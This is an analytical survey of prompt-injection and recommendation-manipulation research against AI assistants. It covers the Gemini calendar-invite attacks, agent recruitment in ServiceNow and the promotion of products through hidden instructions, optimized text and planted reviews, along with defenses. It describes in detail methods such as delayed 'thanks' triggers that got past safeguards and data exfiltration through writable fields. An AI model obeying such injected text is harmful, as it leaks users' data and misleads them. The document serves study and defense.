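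In Miggo's attack, Gemini wrote the summary into an event on Google Calendar, which the user had asked it to consult. Everyone with permission to see the event, including the attacker, could read the summary. The attack needed no outside server, so it would have worked even if Google had cut off Gemini's access to the web.

The Hacker News's report on Miggo's finding quotes a warning from the security company Praetorian that data may leak through any field, log, database entry or file a model can write to, not only calendar events. Praetorian demonstrated this by getting an assistant to encode its operator's hidden instructions in Base64 and write them into form fields. Anyone checking an assistant for the lethal trifecta therefore has to treat every record that the assistant can write and a stranger can read as a possible leak.

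To prevent such leaks, an operator has to control who can read what the assistant writes. For instance, Gemini could make the events it creates private unless the user asks otherwise, which would probably have stopped Miggo's attack. Restricting access is harder in services where records are meant to be shared, such as a support ticket system.

### Windows, a boiler and a video call

In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) had already used calendar invitations to make Gemini act in other applications and control devices in an apartment. They reported their attacks to Google on February 22, 2025, and presented them that August. Most of the attacks began with malicious instructions in an event title. Gemini read the title when the user asked about upcoming events, and carried out the attacker's task when the user later thanked it.

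In the apartment, Gemini opened the windows and turned on the boiler and lights. On an Android phone, it opened Zoom and joined the attacker's meeting, which streamed video of the user. It also opened web pages in the phone's browser. This let the attacker estimate the user's location from the phone's IP address, start a file download, or receive the titles of six meetings in a URL. Another invitation made Gemini delete a random calendar event. The researchers got some of the same results by putting instructions in an email's subject line.

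Google had tried to keep one service from triggering another. In Gemini, a main model called the orchestrator plans the work and passes tasks to separate agents for the calendar, email, home devices and phone. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent's context is private. But the calendar agent has to report the events it finds to the orchestrator, so the attacker's event title reached it too. The orchestrator could then start the agent for home devices.

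The instructions told Gemini to wait for a common reply such as "thanks" before acting. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) reports that this delay got around Google's safety measures. Johann Rehberger had demonstrated the technique against Gemini in February 2024 and again a year later. It probably worked because Gemini acted in a new turn, after a message from the user, rather than immediately after reading outside text. The delay also makes it harder for the user to work out the cause, since the windows open after the user says thanks.

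The study describes 14 scenarios, but the researchers did not run all of them. They argued that the method they used to promote a Kickstarter project would also work for phishing. They relied on an earlier demonstration by Rehberger for the storage of false information in Gemini's memory. They did not build the worm, which would have spread by email much like ZombieAgent.

The researchers tested only their own accounts and report no success rates. Google's Andy Wen told Wired that the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add invitations to a calendar. They replied that some attacks also worked through email subjects or document titles, which that setting doesn't affect. *The Promptware Kill Chain* notes that Gemini might not retrieve a given event, so an invitation that reaches the calendar may still do nothing. Wen said that no malicious hackers had used the flaws and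 that real prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare".

### How the researchers rated the risks

Nassi and colleagues adapted a method that carmakers use to assess cyberattacks. They scored the ease of each attack from 0 to 3 on six factors, with 3 the easiest, and averaged the scores to get its likelihood. Most of the attacks needed only an ordinary computer (3), the skills of a computer science graduate (2), no special timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a routine question from the victim (2):

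(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

A likelihood score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". The researchers then combined the likelihood with the worst effect on the user's safety, privacy, money or daily life. For example, they gave opening the windows the highest impact rating because someone could photograph the user through them, and rated the danger of burglary one step lower.

| Outcome | Risk without new defenses | Estimated risk with the proposed defenses |
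|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user, opening windows, leaking emails, a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Leaking meetings, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive messages, turning on the boiler or lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Nassi and colleagues say that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but they list ten such threats out of 14, or 71%. They may have counted the video attack twice, once for the calendar and once for email, which would make it 11 out of 15, or 73%.

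The last column is an estimate, not a test result. The researchers assume that someone trying to beat all the proposed defenses would need advanced AI skills, a cluster of graphics processors, inside knowledge of the defenses and months of work. The likelihood then falls to

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17

which is just below 1.2, where "unlikely" ends. If any one factor were a point higher, the average would be 1.33 and the six most serious outcomes would rise from medium to high.

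Miggo's attack also gives some reason to doubt the estimate. Its example concerns meetings on Saturday, July 19, which suggests that Miggo tested it in the summer of 2025, around the time Google was introducing its new defenses. Miggo got past Google's defenses with a few plain sentences, although those defenses were not identical to the ones Nassi and colleagues proposed.

### Google's changes

In a statement printed with the study, Google calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded videos of them working. Google responded to the study by making Gemini ask for confirmation before more of the operations the company considers risky, including those that involve a user's work data, several applications or household devices. It also improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier that looks for malicious instructions in outside text. Google then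 reran the researchers' prompts with many variations and reported that the defenses held, but it published no figures.

*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) is a more recent account from Google's security team. Google keeps its rules on confirmations, web addresses and sequences of tool calls in one central system. Staff can block a new attack by changing a setting there, which is faster than retraining a model. Gavish says that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

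### A support ticket that recruits other agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal records. Its Now Assist product includes agents that can find one another and share a task. In 2025 Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security company AppOmni, showed that someone could write text in a ticket that exploited this feature to reach data they were not allowed to see.

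Costello created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's. This user filed a ticket whose description told any agent reading it to copy the text of a confidential ticket into the new one, and to get help from other agents if necessary. An administrator then used an agent that sorts tickets into categories. ServiceNow's software found a second agent that could read and change records, and that agent copied the text. The low-level user could then read it by opening their own ticket, so this attack needed no web request either.

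The attack worked because Now Assist agents normally have the permissions of whoever starts the task, not of whoever wrote the text they read. In other tests, Costello got agents to email data out and to make an ordinary user an administrator. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on during all of the tests.

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended. It updated its documentation to explain the risk and, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, emailed customers about it. By early 2026 the feature was still on by default. ServiceNow's position is reasonable because the product is built around specialized agents that work together, and customers can change the settings. The company did quickly fix another flaw AppOmni found, BodySnatcher, which let an outsider impersonate a user by knowing their email address.

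When a company deploys agents to the same chat channel, ServiceNow automatically puts them in one team and lets them find each other, often without the company realizing it. Costello thinks companies should have to switch this feature on themselves. His company sells a tool that monitors these agents, so it benefits from the concern, but he is right about the default because a customer who doesn't know that the agents can recruit each other has not accepted the risk.

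Making the feature optional would not protect companies that choose to use it. AppOmni also recommends dividing agents into small teams, so that an agent that reads tickets can't call one that changes records. This limits the damage even if the injection succeeds, but it also prevents some of the cooperation between agents that customers want. The AI Agent Index, a database at MIT, lists the finding as research, not as an incident.

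When Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, tried similar attacks on cooperating agents in Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon's built-in guardrail stopped all of them. The guardrail might still miss a request worded like the user's own, as Google's filter did.

### What confirmation prompts can catch

AppOmni's main recommendation is supervised mode, in which a person approves each sensitive action. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) also advises companies to disable a setting that lets supervised tools run without approval. The setting is off by default, according to ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference*, so most companies have nothing to change. Costello told AdExchanger that human approval was the only real fix, but acknowledged that it would undercut the purpose of automation.

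Asking users to confirm an action works best when the action has nothing to do with their request. Someone who has just thanked Gemini for reading out their meetings will probably refuse a confirmation prompt to open the windows. If ordinary software enforces the confirmation, the model does not have to recognize the injection.

Asking the user for approval works less well when the action looks normal. If Gemini had asked Miggo's victim to approve a new event titled "free", the victim might well have agreed, unless the prompt also showed the event's description and who could read it. An administrator sorting tickets would face the same problem, because the agent's request to update a ticket looks routine. To catch the leak, the administrator would have to notice that the new text came from someone else's ticket.

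A command's text can also look harmless, as in 0DIN's test. The Hacker News describes a flaw in Cursor that let injected text quietly change environment variables. When the developer later approved a harmless command, such as one that lists versions of a project, the command ran the attacker's code. The report also mentions a malicious plugin for Claude Code that could bypass human approval.

Nassi and colleagues suggest running each request twice, with and without the outside text, and asking for approval only if the resulting actions differ. This would probably have flagged Miggo's attack, since a question about free time does not normally create an event. But if a user asks Gemini to act on today's emails, the actions should depend on the emails, so Gemini would ask for approval almost every time and people would soon stop reading the requests.

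They also propose requiring confirmation whenever an agent uses a second tool in the same step. Miggo's attack read the calendar and then wrote to it, so this rule should have triggered a confirmation request, but the user would still have had to understand what the new event contained.

Asking users to confirm actions can't prevent attacks that only change what the assistant tells them, because there is no action to refuse. In one of the 2025 tests, Gemini told the user that their medical results were bad and then verbally abused them. In another, it recommended investing in a Kickstarter project.

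Nassi and colleagues also want assistants to report what they have done and offer a button to undo it. This would help if an assistant had deleted a meeting or opened a window, but a user can't take back a meeting summary that the attacker has already read.

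## Search assistants and plugins: instructions to recommend or cite a source

People now ask assistants which camera or hotel to choose and may never open the pages the assistant read. A company might therefore want the kind of recommendation that injected text got from Gemini for a Kickstarter project. Researchers use the term "preference manipulation" for writing a page or tool description so that a model favors it over competitors.

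### What a promoter controls and wants

The attacker owns something the assistant may read, such as a company website, a listing in an online store or the description of a plugin. They can write anything there, true or false, but can't change the user's question, the model or anyone else's page. *SCI-Defense* (2026), which deals with product rankings, also assumes a seller can test different wordings on a ranking model and keep the one that works best. Shoppers read the same listing, so the seller prefers text that sounds natural.

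A search assistant reads only some of the results its search engine returns, so the promoter's page has to rank high enough to be one of them, though perhaps not very high. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot about popular topics. In half of the searches, Copilot read at least one page from outside Bing's top ten. A plugin has to be available in the assistant before the model can choose it.

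Promoters want different things, so researchers need different measures. Nestaas and colleagues counted a recommendation when a sentence in the answer recommended the product, and a citation when the answer linked to the page. A page can be cited without its product being recommended, because Bing often linked to every page once in an opening summary before it recommended anything. A promoter may also want the assistant to leave out a rival, so researchers count the answers that omit it. With plugins, they check which one the model called. Several newer studies record a product's place in a ranked list, which shows how far it moved.

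A citation can be valuable even if the assistant recommends nothing, since it sends readers to the page and makes the page look reliable. *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026) describes a model trained to rewrite the short extract shown with a search result. An AI overview cited a result with a rewritten extract even when the experimenters had added irrelevant or harmful text to the extract, but it left the result out when they put such text in the title. The training signal came from the same overview model, so the rewritten extracts might be less effective with other models.

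Promoters usually want to hide the manipulation from the user. On a web page, they can make the injected text invisible and tell the model not to mention it. With plugins, they often don't need to hide anything, because the user rarely sees why the model chose one tool over another.

### Invented cameras on Bing

Nestaas and colleagues tested preference manipulation on two live search assistants, Bing Copilot and Perplexity. The user only asked the assistant to search, whereas the victim in the earlier Bing attack by Greshake and colleagues had the malicious page open in the browser.

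The researchers set up 50 pages on their own site, spylab.ai, for invented cameras, books and news stories. Some pages contained an instruction in tiny white text that imitated a message from the system's operator. It called the camera on that page the best one to buy and told the model not to mention any others.

In a test with two similar cameras, the attack made Bing recommend the attacker's camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Bing had always recommended both without the attack, so the difference came from Bing leaving the other camera out of some answers.

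The researchers then had their invented cameras, which had no reputation, compete with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time without an attack and 59.4% of the time with an attack of one or two hidden sentences. That was slightly more often than it recommended the real cameras (57.9%).

An explicit instruction usually worked best, but greeting Bing by name and praising the product was sometimes enough. Repeating the user's words also helped. When the user asked for the best camera and the injected text called the product the best camera to buy, Bing mentioned only that camera in 36% of answers, compared with at most 9% for other wordings.

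The main weakness of these tests is that the researchers told the assistant to look on spylab.ai and often listed the products by name, which real shoppers don't do. They did this because their pages ranked too low to appear in ordinary searches, and it also kept fake products out of other people's results. But the tests therefore don't show whether a real promoter could get a page retrieved, which may be the hardest part.

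They therefore ran a smaller test without naming a site. The lab's GitHub page already ranked well in searches for the lab, so they added a footnote there claiming that GitHub was the only reliable source about it. Three models used through Perplexity repeated the claim in all 23 trials in which they read the page. Perplexity's default model left out the lab's official website in seven of eight trials, and GPT-4o left it out in all eight. Claude 3 Opus left it out in only two of seven, but in four of the other five it cited the site only to say that it couldn't be trusted.

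Bing also followed the footnote in all five of its trials, but it normally leaves out the official website anyway, so the omission is weak evidence that the footnote had any effect. The test shows that the attack can work in an ordinary search. However, the query was about a small research group, with few other sources to compete with the footnote, whereas a search for the best camera brings up many competing pages.

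An instruction on one page can promote another. The researchers put an instruction on a news page for Bing to cite only an invented newspaper, the Nachmittag Post. This worked at most 25% of the time, whereas direct attacks, placed on the promoted product's own page, worked 95% to 100% of the time. It worked best when the page with the instruction was the last one Bing read. In 80% of the successful attempts, Bing didn't mention that page, so a company could benefit from such an attack and plausibly deny involvement.

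The researchers reported their findings to the affected companies in March 2024. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and was working on further protections, but the researchers do not report a completed fix.

### Choosing between plugins

For the plugin tests, Nestaas and colleagues wrote plugins described as retrieving news or flight schedules, then changed only the descriptions. They tested GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both long since replaced. An attack made a model choose a plugin up to 7.2 times as often as a comparable one. In some cases, the selection rate rose from 0% to more than 90%.

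Ordinary advertising in a plugin's description had little effect, even when it called the plugin the best news source on the internet. A description that accused the makers of every other tool of serious crimes worked much better. The researchers write that such exaggerated claims work without an explicit instruction to choose the plugin. But the example they print ends with that instruction, so it doesn't show whether the claims or the instruction made the model choose the plugin.

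When the choice included a neutral plugin that collected news from many sources, Claude tended to choose it, while GPT-4 Turbo mostly chose plugins for a single source such as the BBC or CNN. An attack therefore had to overcome Claude's tendency before Claude would use a single-source plugin at all, and one attack was enough to do that.

### When every seller attacks

If one company gains from an attack, its competitors have a reason to copy it. Nestaas and colleagues tested this by asking Bing and Perplexity to recommend a product from four listings and varying how many contained an attack. Sellers who attacked did better than those who did not, however many others had already attacked. But as more sellers attacked, the assistants recommended all the products less often than when nobody attacked.

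This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all are worse off if everyone acts selfishly than if no one does. The two-camera test on Bing gives a rough idea of the stakes if we assume that each user buys a recommended camera, choosing at random if there are two. Before any attack, Bing always recommends both cameras, so sellers A and B each get half of the sales.

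Now A attacks, and Bing recommends A's camera 2.5 times as often as B's. If A's camera still appears in every answer, B's appears in 40% of them. A gets every sale from the 60% of answers without B's camera and half of the sales from the rest:

A's share = 0.60 + 0.40 / 2 = 0.80

B's share = 0.40 / 2 = 0.20

If B attacks as well, the two sellers are equal again, but the assistant may refuse to recommend anything. Let c be the share of answers that still contain a recommendation, and assume that users who get no recommendation buy neither camera. Each seller then gets c/2 of the original sales.

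| | B does not attack | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A does not attack | A 50%, B 50% | A 20%, B 80% |
| A attacks | A 80%, B 20% | A and B each get c/2 |

Once A has attacked, B gains by attacking too if c/2 is more than 20%, which means c is more than 40%. If both attack and c is below 100%, both sellers are worse off than at the start. For example, if 70% of answers still recommended a camera, each seller would get 35% of the original sales. Neither would gain by stopping alone, because its share would fall to 20%.

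If c is below 40%, a second attack would reduce B's sales, so B has no reason to launch one. This could happen with a cautious model. Claude 3 Opus, used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend any product when it met several attacks. When several news plugins contained attacks, Claude went back to the neutral plugin or chose none. But if Claude was already ignoring a provider's plugin, the provider lost nothing by attacking.

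Ordinary search engine optimization can also turn into an arms race, but it gives a company no clear way to push a competitor down the results. When an assistant reads the pages, the company can try to do this by writing that the competitor's site is unsafe, which the model may believe.

### Instructions that lower a brand's standing

Newer models vary in how they respond to these instructions. *The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026) found that an explicit instruction to recommend a product made two Claude models recommend it much less often and GPT models recommend it more often.

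Paeng gave each model 40 Korean-language documents about wireless earbuds from nine brands and asked for a ranking. The target was a pair made by Edifier. Two models were also tested without documents, and neither ever recommended that brand. Paeng added an instruction to one of the four documents about Edifier, making it about 10% longer, and counted how often the earbuds came first or second. A combined version also tripled the document's length and added sensational praise and an unfounded claim to be number one.

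| Model | No attack | Instruction only | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% | 0% |

Sonnet and Opus ranked other brands higher. None of the Claude models refused to answer or warned the user. Three GPT-5 models, tested with the instruction in a longer document, moved in the opposite direction, with GPT-5.4 rising from 24% to 82%.

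The fall for Opus is far too large to be chance. The evidence for Sonnet is weaker. Its count fell from 13 to 4 in 50 trials with the instruction, and Paeng did not adjust that result for the many comparisons made.

A model that ignored only the altered document should recommend Edifier as often as it would if that document didn't exist. To check this, Paeng replaced the document with a review of another brand. Opus then recommended the Edifier earbuds in 28% of trials, compared with 8% with the instruction and 0% with the combined version. The instruction had therefore made Opus discount Edifier's three unaltered documents as well. Sonnet recommended the earbuds in 8% of trials after the replacement, the same as with the instruction alone, so there is little sign that it discounted the other documents.

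Opus's rankings also didn't match its stated plan. When Paeng had it check each document for injected instructions before ranking, it found the instruction every time. In 96% of trials it wrote that it would judge the products on their merits, but it ranked the earbuds in the top two only 4% of the time. A list of criteria such as battery life and price raised that rate to 36%, which was more than a warning about manipulation achieved but still well below 54%.

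Paeng suggests that safety training leads the model to treat the instruction as a violation and to distrust the whole brand, but the experiments don't establish this. OpenAI also gives its models safety training, and Haiku showed no clear drop from the instruction alone. Paeng acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of a model's size from those of its training, and that Opus might be reacting to the brand's name as a keyword.

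Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, found that instructions also did little to help promoters on a newer Claude model. They saved the web pages Claude had found for four travel and restaurant questions, then edited one page and kept the others and their order fixed. A second model rewrote the edit up to 20 times to move a chosen business to the top of Claude's list of recommendations.

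They scored each trial by how far the business rose. If its rank was ρ₀ at the start and ρ* at its best, in a list of length L, the score is

(ρ₀ − ρ*) / (L − 1)

with a maximum of 1. A business missing from the list counts as one place below the last. Instructions in the visible text scored an average of 0.042 on Claude Sonnet 5, over six trials. A single business that moved from unlisted to fifth in a list of five would produce that average by itself, since (6 − 5) / 4 = 0.25 and 0.25 / 6 ≈ 0.042. On the smaller Haiku 4.5, instructions scored 0.375. Plain claims that the business ranked first, with no command to the model, scored 0.917 on Sonnet and 1.000 on Haiku.

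These results fit Paeng's but can't confirm that instructions backfire. In the Sonnet trials, the business was missing from the list before the attack, so the attack couldn't have lowered its rank. Caville and colleagues also recorded the best result from up to 20 attempts, which would hide any attempt that backfired. Both studies tested documents, not tool descriptions, so they don't show whether newer models would still choose a plugin that slanders its competitors.

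### Whether a company could sabotage a rival

If a clumsy instruction damages the brand it praises, a company could harm a competitor by planting one that praises the competitor's brand. Paeng raises this as a technical possibility but did not test it against a live service.

The saboteur might not need access to the competitor's website. The altered document in Paeng's test was a blog review, which anyone can publish. It was one of 40 documents, yet Opus stopped recommending the brand in the combined version. The competitor would find nothing wrong with its own pages. If somebody discovered the instruction, the competitor would look responsible, because the text promotes its product. Nestaas and colleagues mention an older version of this trick, in which a company promotes a competitor by forbidden methods, hoping that a search engine will punish the competitor.

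But the saboteur would have to know which model the customer's assistant uses. If the assistant behaved like the GPT models in Paeng's tests, the planted review would send customers to the competitor. A company can't easily aim a public web page at users of one assistant, although Paul's fake coffee shop showed that a server can show a page only to Claude.

Damage may also vary by brand. When Paeng used the combined version on one document about Apple's earbuds, Opus's rate fell from 76% to 42%. With Samsung's earbuds, it fell from 34% to 20%, which could be chance. Apple had eight documents in the collection and Samsung seven, so having more honest reviews does not reliably protect a brand. The instruction in Apple's document had no clear effect on Edifier, so the model didn't distrust the whole collection.

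Sabotage therefore seems possible but unreliable, at least for now. Developers could make it less attractive by having the assistant discard a suspicious page without penalizing the company the page promotes. Paeng's prompts did not achieve this, even when Opus's output included a promise to do it. Software that removes the page before the model processes it should work better, if it detects the instruction.

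### Text tuned by trial and error

A promoter can influence rankings without an obvious command. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a method that adjusts the added text until the model produces the desired ranking.

CORE has a language model draft an argument for placing the product at the top. It adds this to the product's description, gives all the descriptions to the target model and compares the resulting ranking with the desired one. If the two aren't similar enough, another model revises the draft, and the process repeats. One version of the text reads like a shopper reasoning through the options, and another like a review by someone who has bought the product. The promoter needs access only to the target model's answers.

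The researchers collected the top ten Amazon search results in each of 15 product categories and tried to promote the last one in each list. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3. Without the added text, the models mostly kept Amazon's order and never put the last product in the top five. With the most effective kind of text, the product reached first place in 80.3% of cases, the top three in 86.6% and the top five in 91.4%.

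A third version of CORE uses a string of characters optimized on a smaller model. It reached first place much less often, in roughly a third of cases. It is also easy to detect, because a program that measures how predictable text is will flag the string as gibberish. The imitation reviews scored close to ordinary product descriptions on this measure.

These success rates are higher than a real seller could expect. Jin and colleagues gave the product descriptions directly to the models, so the models always received the edited text. They also tuned the text against the same model they tested it on.

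### Getting past the search engine

In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether promotional text still works when it has to pass through a search system first. A search engine picked ten products from an Amazon collection, a language model reordered them and passed on the top five, and the same model then recommended three. They chose products that had ranked last of the ten without an attack, so the system would not otherwise have recommended them.

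The researchers tried seven attacks, with 200 products for each of two search engines. The table covers the 200 products tested with the keyword-based engine. For comparison, the last column shows the result when they guaranteed the product a place among the ten.

| Added text | In the top ten | In the top five | Recommended | Recommended if the top ten was guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed command to override the task | 101 | 31 | 24 | 82 |
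| TAP, an injection refined by another model | 179 | 81 | 79 | 114 |
| CORE, review style | 179 | 122 | 93 | 103 |
| CORE, reasoning style | 182 | 125 | 96 | 89 |
| Optimized strings (range for three methods) | 133–156 | 2–8 | 1–5 | 3–4 |

Almost half of the products with the fixed command dropped out at the first stage, because a search engine looks for text that matches the query and a block of instructions to a language model dilutes the match. CORE's reasoning style did slightly better in the full system than with a guaranteed place, because its text repeats the user's query, which makes the product easier to find.

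Averaged over both search engines, the fixed command led to a recommendation in about 15% of cases, and the two styles of CORE did so in 47% and 54%. Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests overstated the danger. They are clearly right about the fixed command, but their conclusion doesn't explain why the optimized strings failed, since those did just as badly when the product was sure to be among the ten.

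It also explains little of the difference between these results for CORE and the 86.6% that Jin and colleagues reported for the top three. Even with a guaranteed place among the ten, CORE's rates in this test were only 45% to 59%. Other differences between the tests, such as the model and the extra reordering stage, must account for most of the gap. Yin and colleagues used one small model, Qwen3-8B, which they chose partly because it is easy to attack. Real stores also consider ratings and sales, which a seller can't change by editing a description.

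The most effective text for a promoter is therefore relevant to the query and contains no obvious command, which also makes it hard to filter. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small model that detects injections, caught nearly all the fixed commands but almost none of the CORE text. After Yin and colleagues trained it on examples of such attacks, it detected most of them, including CORE. They did not test the retrained model against sellers who rewrite their text to evade it.

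In a realistic mix of about nine honest listings for every manipulated one, roughly 29% of the listings that the retrained detector flagged were honest. *SCI-Defense* sets a stricter standard, under which the platform should leave honest sellers alone and record a reason for every demotion so that it can notify the seller and allow an appeal.

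## Planted reviews and forum posts: promotion without instructions

A filter that removed every instruction from the pages an assistant reads would still leave any false claims in place. Suppose a user asks for the best Mexican restaurant near Austin. The assistant has to rely on what other people have written. If a forum comment says that locals love a certain restaurant, passing that on is what the user wanted, but the restaurant's owner may have written the comment.

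### Bad evidence instead of a new task

A planted claim gives the model bad evidence for the user's task, whereas an injected instruction gives it a task that the user did not set. A model that ignored every command in a web page would still be misled by planted claims, because it has to use the page's contents to answer the question.

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) hid text in parts of a web page that visitors don't see, wording it either as an instruction to the model or as information about a product. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the attacker's product for one of 44 questions when the text was an instruction, and for eight when it was information.

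Some claims in fake reviews work much better than others. Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Servitude*, gave models a page of reviews of travel services such as diving centers and taxi drivers. A quarter of the reviews were fake and recommended an invented company. When the fake reviews also reported a safety hazard at the established companies, such as a lapsed certification, the models chose the invented company for 60.4% of queries. The rate was only 8.2% when the fake reviews accused the established companies of unethical conduct, and 6.8% when they simply praised the invented one.

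The researchers think that models trained to avoid harm rule out any company with a reported hazard, leaving only the attacker's. This fits the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, which the safety reviews swayed more than other kinds of persuasion did. But on four of the six models, detailed comparisons of service quality worked better than safety warnings, so specific details seem to matter at least as much as alarm.

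Software that looks for injected commands mostly misses such reviews. One detector, from ProtectAI, flagged 46% of the explicit instructions but none of the safety reviews. Another, Lakera Guard, flagged 84% of the explicit instructions and 22% of the safety reviews. Lakera Guard also flagged 8% of the genuine reviews, so some of its detections of fake ones may be false alarms.

### Optimization, deceptive marketing and attack

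Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing web content so that AI systems are more likely to find, cite or recommend it. Much of it is harmless. For example, a hotel that puts its prices and check-in times in plain text helps both AI assistants and guests.

At the other extreme, *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) describes an industry that China's state broadcaster exposed in March 2026. Its operators, who also call their service optimization, planted fake reviews online and could get an invented brand into the top recommendations of popular Chinese assistants within hours.

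Most cases lie between the two. A seller can leave out a drawback, quote only the kindest review, or present its own page as an independent buyer's guide. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such techniques on 600 shopping questions about products such as baby monitors and office chairs. For each question, they saved the products and web sources that ChatGPT's shopping tool had found, then rewrote one seller's page to promote a product that suited the user poorly. The tested models received these saved sources instead of searching the web.

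Google's Gemma 4 31B placed the unsuitable product in its top three 3.4% of the time when the page was truthful. This rose to 75.4% when the page falsely claimed that the product met the user's requirements, and to 79.3% when the page emphasized the product's popularity. The popularity version was not designed to make a false claim of suitability or to remove the drawback, so a ban on false statements would miss some of the most effective pages.

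Often a reader can't tell from the text alone whether a review or post is planted. "We switched to this place and never looked back" is an honest opinion if a customer wrote it and a deception if the owner did. Review sites faced this problem years ago and, as Zendel and colleagues explain, came to rely on signals outside the text, such as which accounts review the same businesses within a short period. An assistant that receives only the text of a page can't check those signals.

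A reasonable test is whether the claim is true and readers can tell who is making it. The hotel passes this test, but the owner posing as a customer fails. The line between deceptive marketing and an attack is harder to draw because it depends mostly on what the page promotes. Someone can use the same technique to sell a mediocre office chair, send people to a fraudulent clinic or get a developer to install malicious software.

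### Forum pages that research agents keep reading

Deep-research agents run many searches before they write a report, but this may do little to dilute a planted claim. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that different questions on a topic often led to the same few pages, and that anyone could add to many of those pages.

They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three openly available agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two household appliances. Repeated pages were most common for questions about canceling Comcast's internet service, and there were almost none for questions about weight-loss supplements, probably because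 health authorities dominate the results on that topic.

An attacker can rewrite a Wikipedia article itself, but on Reddit they can only add a post or comment. Moderators may delete the planted text, and the researchers did not measure how long it would stay up. But one editor wrote hundreds of false articles about Russian history for the Chinese Wikipedia, and they went undiscovered for more than a decade.

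The researchers simulated the attack without posting anything. For each topic and agent, they chose the user-written page that the agent had retrieved most often. Whenever the agent's search returned that page, their software added a sentence of about 13 words to the result's short extract. The sentence praised an invented business. GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, then wrote the report.

The attack succeeds if the agent retrieves the page (E) and then names the business in its report (M). No report named the business unless the agent had retrieved the page, so

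P(M) = P(E) × P(M | E).

| Agent | Retrieved the page, P(E) | Named the business after retrieving it, P(M given E) | Named the business, all runs, P(M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The range of 38% to 51% in the paper's summary covers only the runs in which the agent had retrieved the page. The last column better reflects the risk for someone asking about one of these topics.

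This test favored the attacker by assuming that the search engine would show the planted sentence in its extract. A real engine might choose a different part of the thread. The researchers also added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, using three pages per topic. The agents then named the business in 18% to 31% of all runs, although the planted text made up less than 4% of what they had retrieved.

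The result also depended on what the planted text promoted. STORM recommended an invented roadside assistance company every time it retrieved the planted text about it, but never recommended an invented cryptocurrency.

For commercial products, the researchers could examine only the citations. User-written pages accounted for 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports, but only three of 748 (0.4%) in OpenAI's. This suggests that OpenAI's agent is much less exposed to planted posts, though an agent can also use pages it doesn't cite. Neither figure measures how often an attack would succeed.

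After the researchers released a draft, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements realized that promoters were already targeting it and changed their rules. The researchers then simulated the attack on 460 questions about supplements that have little evidence behind them. The agent named a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

Blocking all user-written sites would stop this attack. When the researchers tried it on Co-STORM, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still consider the loss from blocking these sites substantial, because the score doesn't measure what people value in advice from other customers. That is plausible for someone trying to leave Comcast, but their results don't support it.

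### Fake agreement between websites

Chen and colleagues measured how often a search agent endorses a product promoted by manipulated pages. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology and tested 13 models on each. The models searched a saved copy of real Google results in which the researchers had replaced one or more of the top results with their own pages, so the manipulated pages were certain to appear.

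| What the attacker planted | Endorsed, average of 13 models | Endorsed by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden claim | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Claim only in the search extract | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three pages, the later ones citing the earlier | 37.2% | 65.9% |

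On Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate rose from 39% when one source supported the claim to 55% with two different sources and 77% with three. Repeating a single institutional page had almost no effect. An attacker would therefore do better to publish several modest sites than to copy one institutional page.

Across all six methods, Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the product in 31.4% of cases, GPT-5.4-mini in 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Claude often flagged some results as looking coordinated and based its answer on the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched little and seems to have relied on its training.

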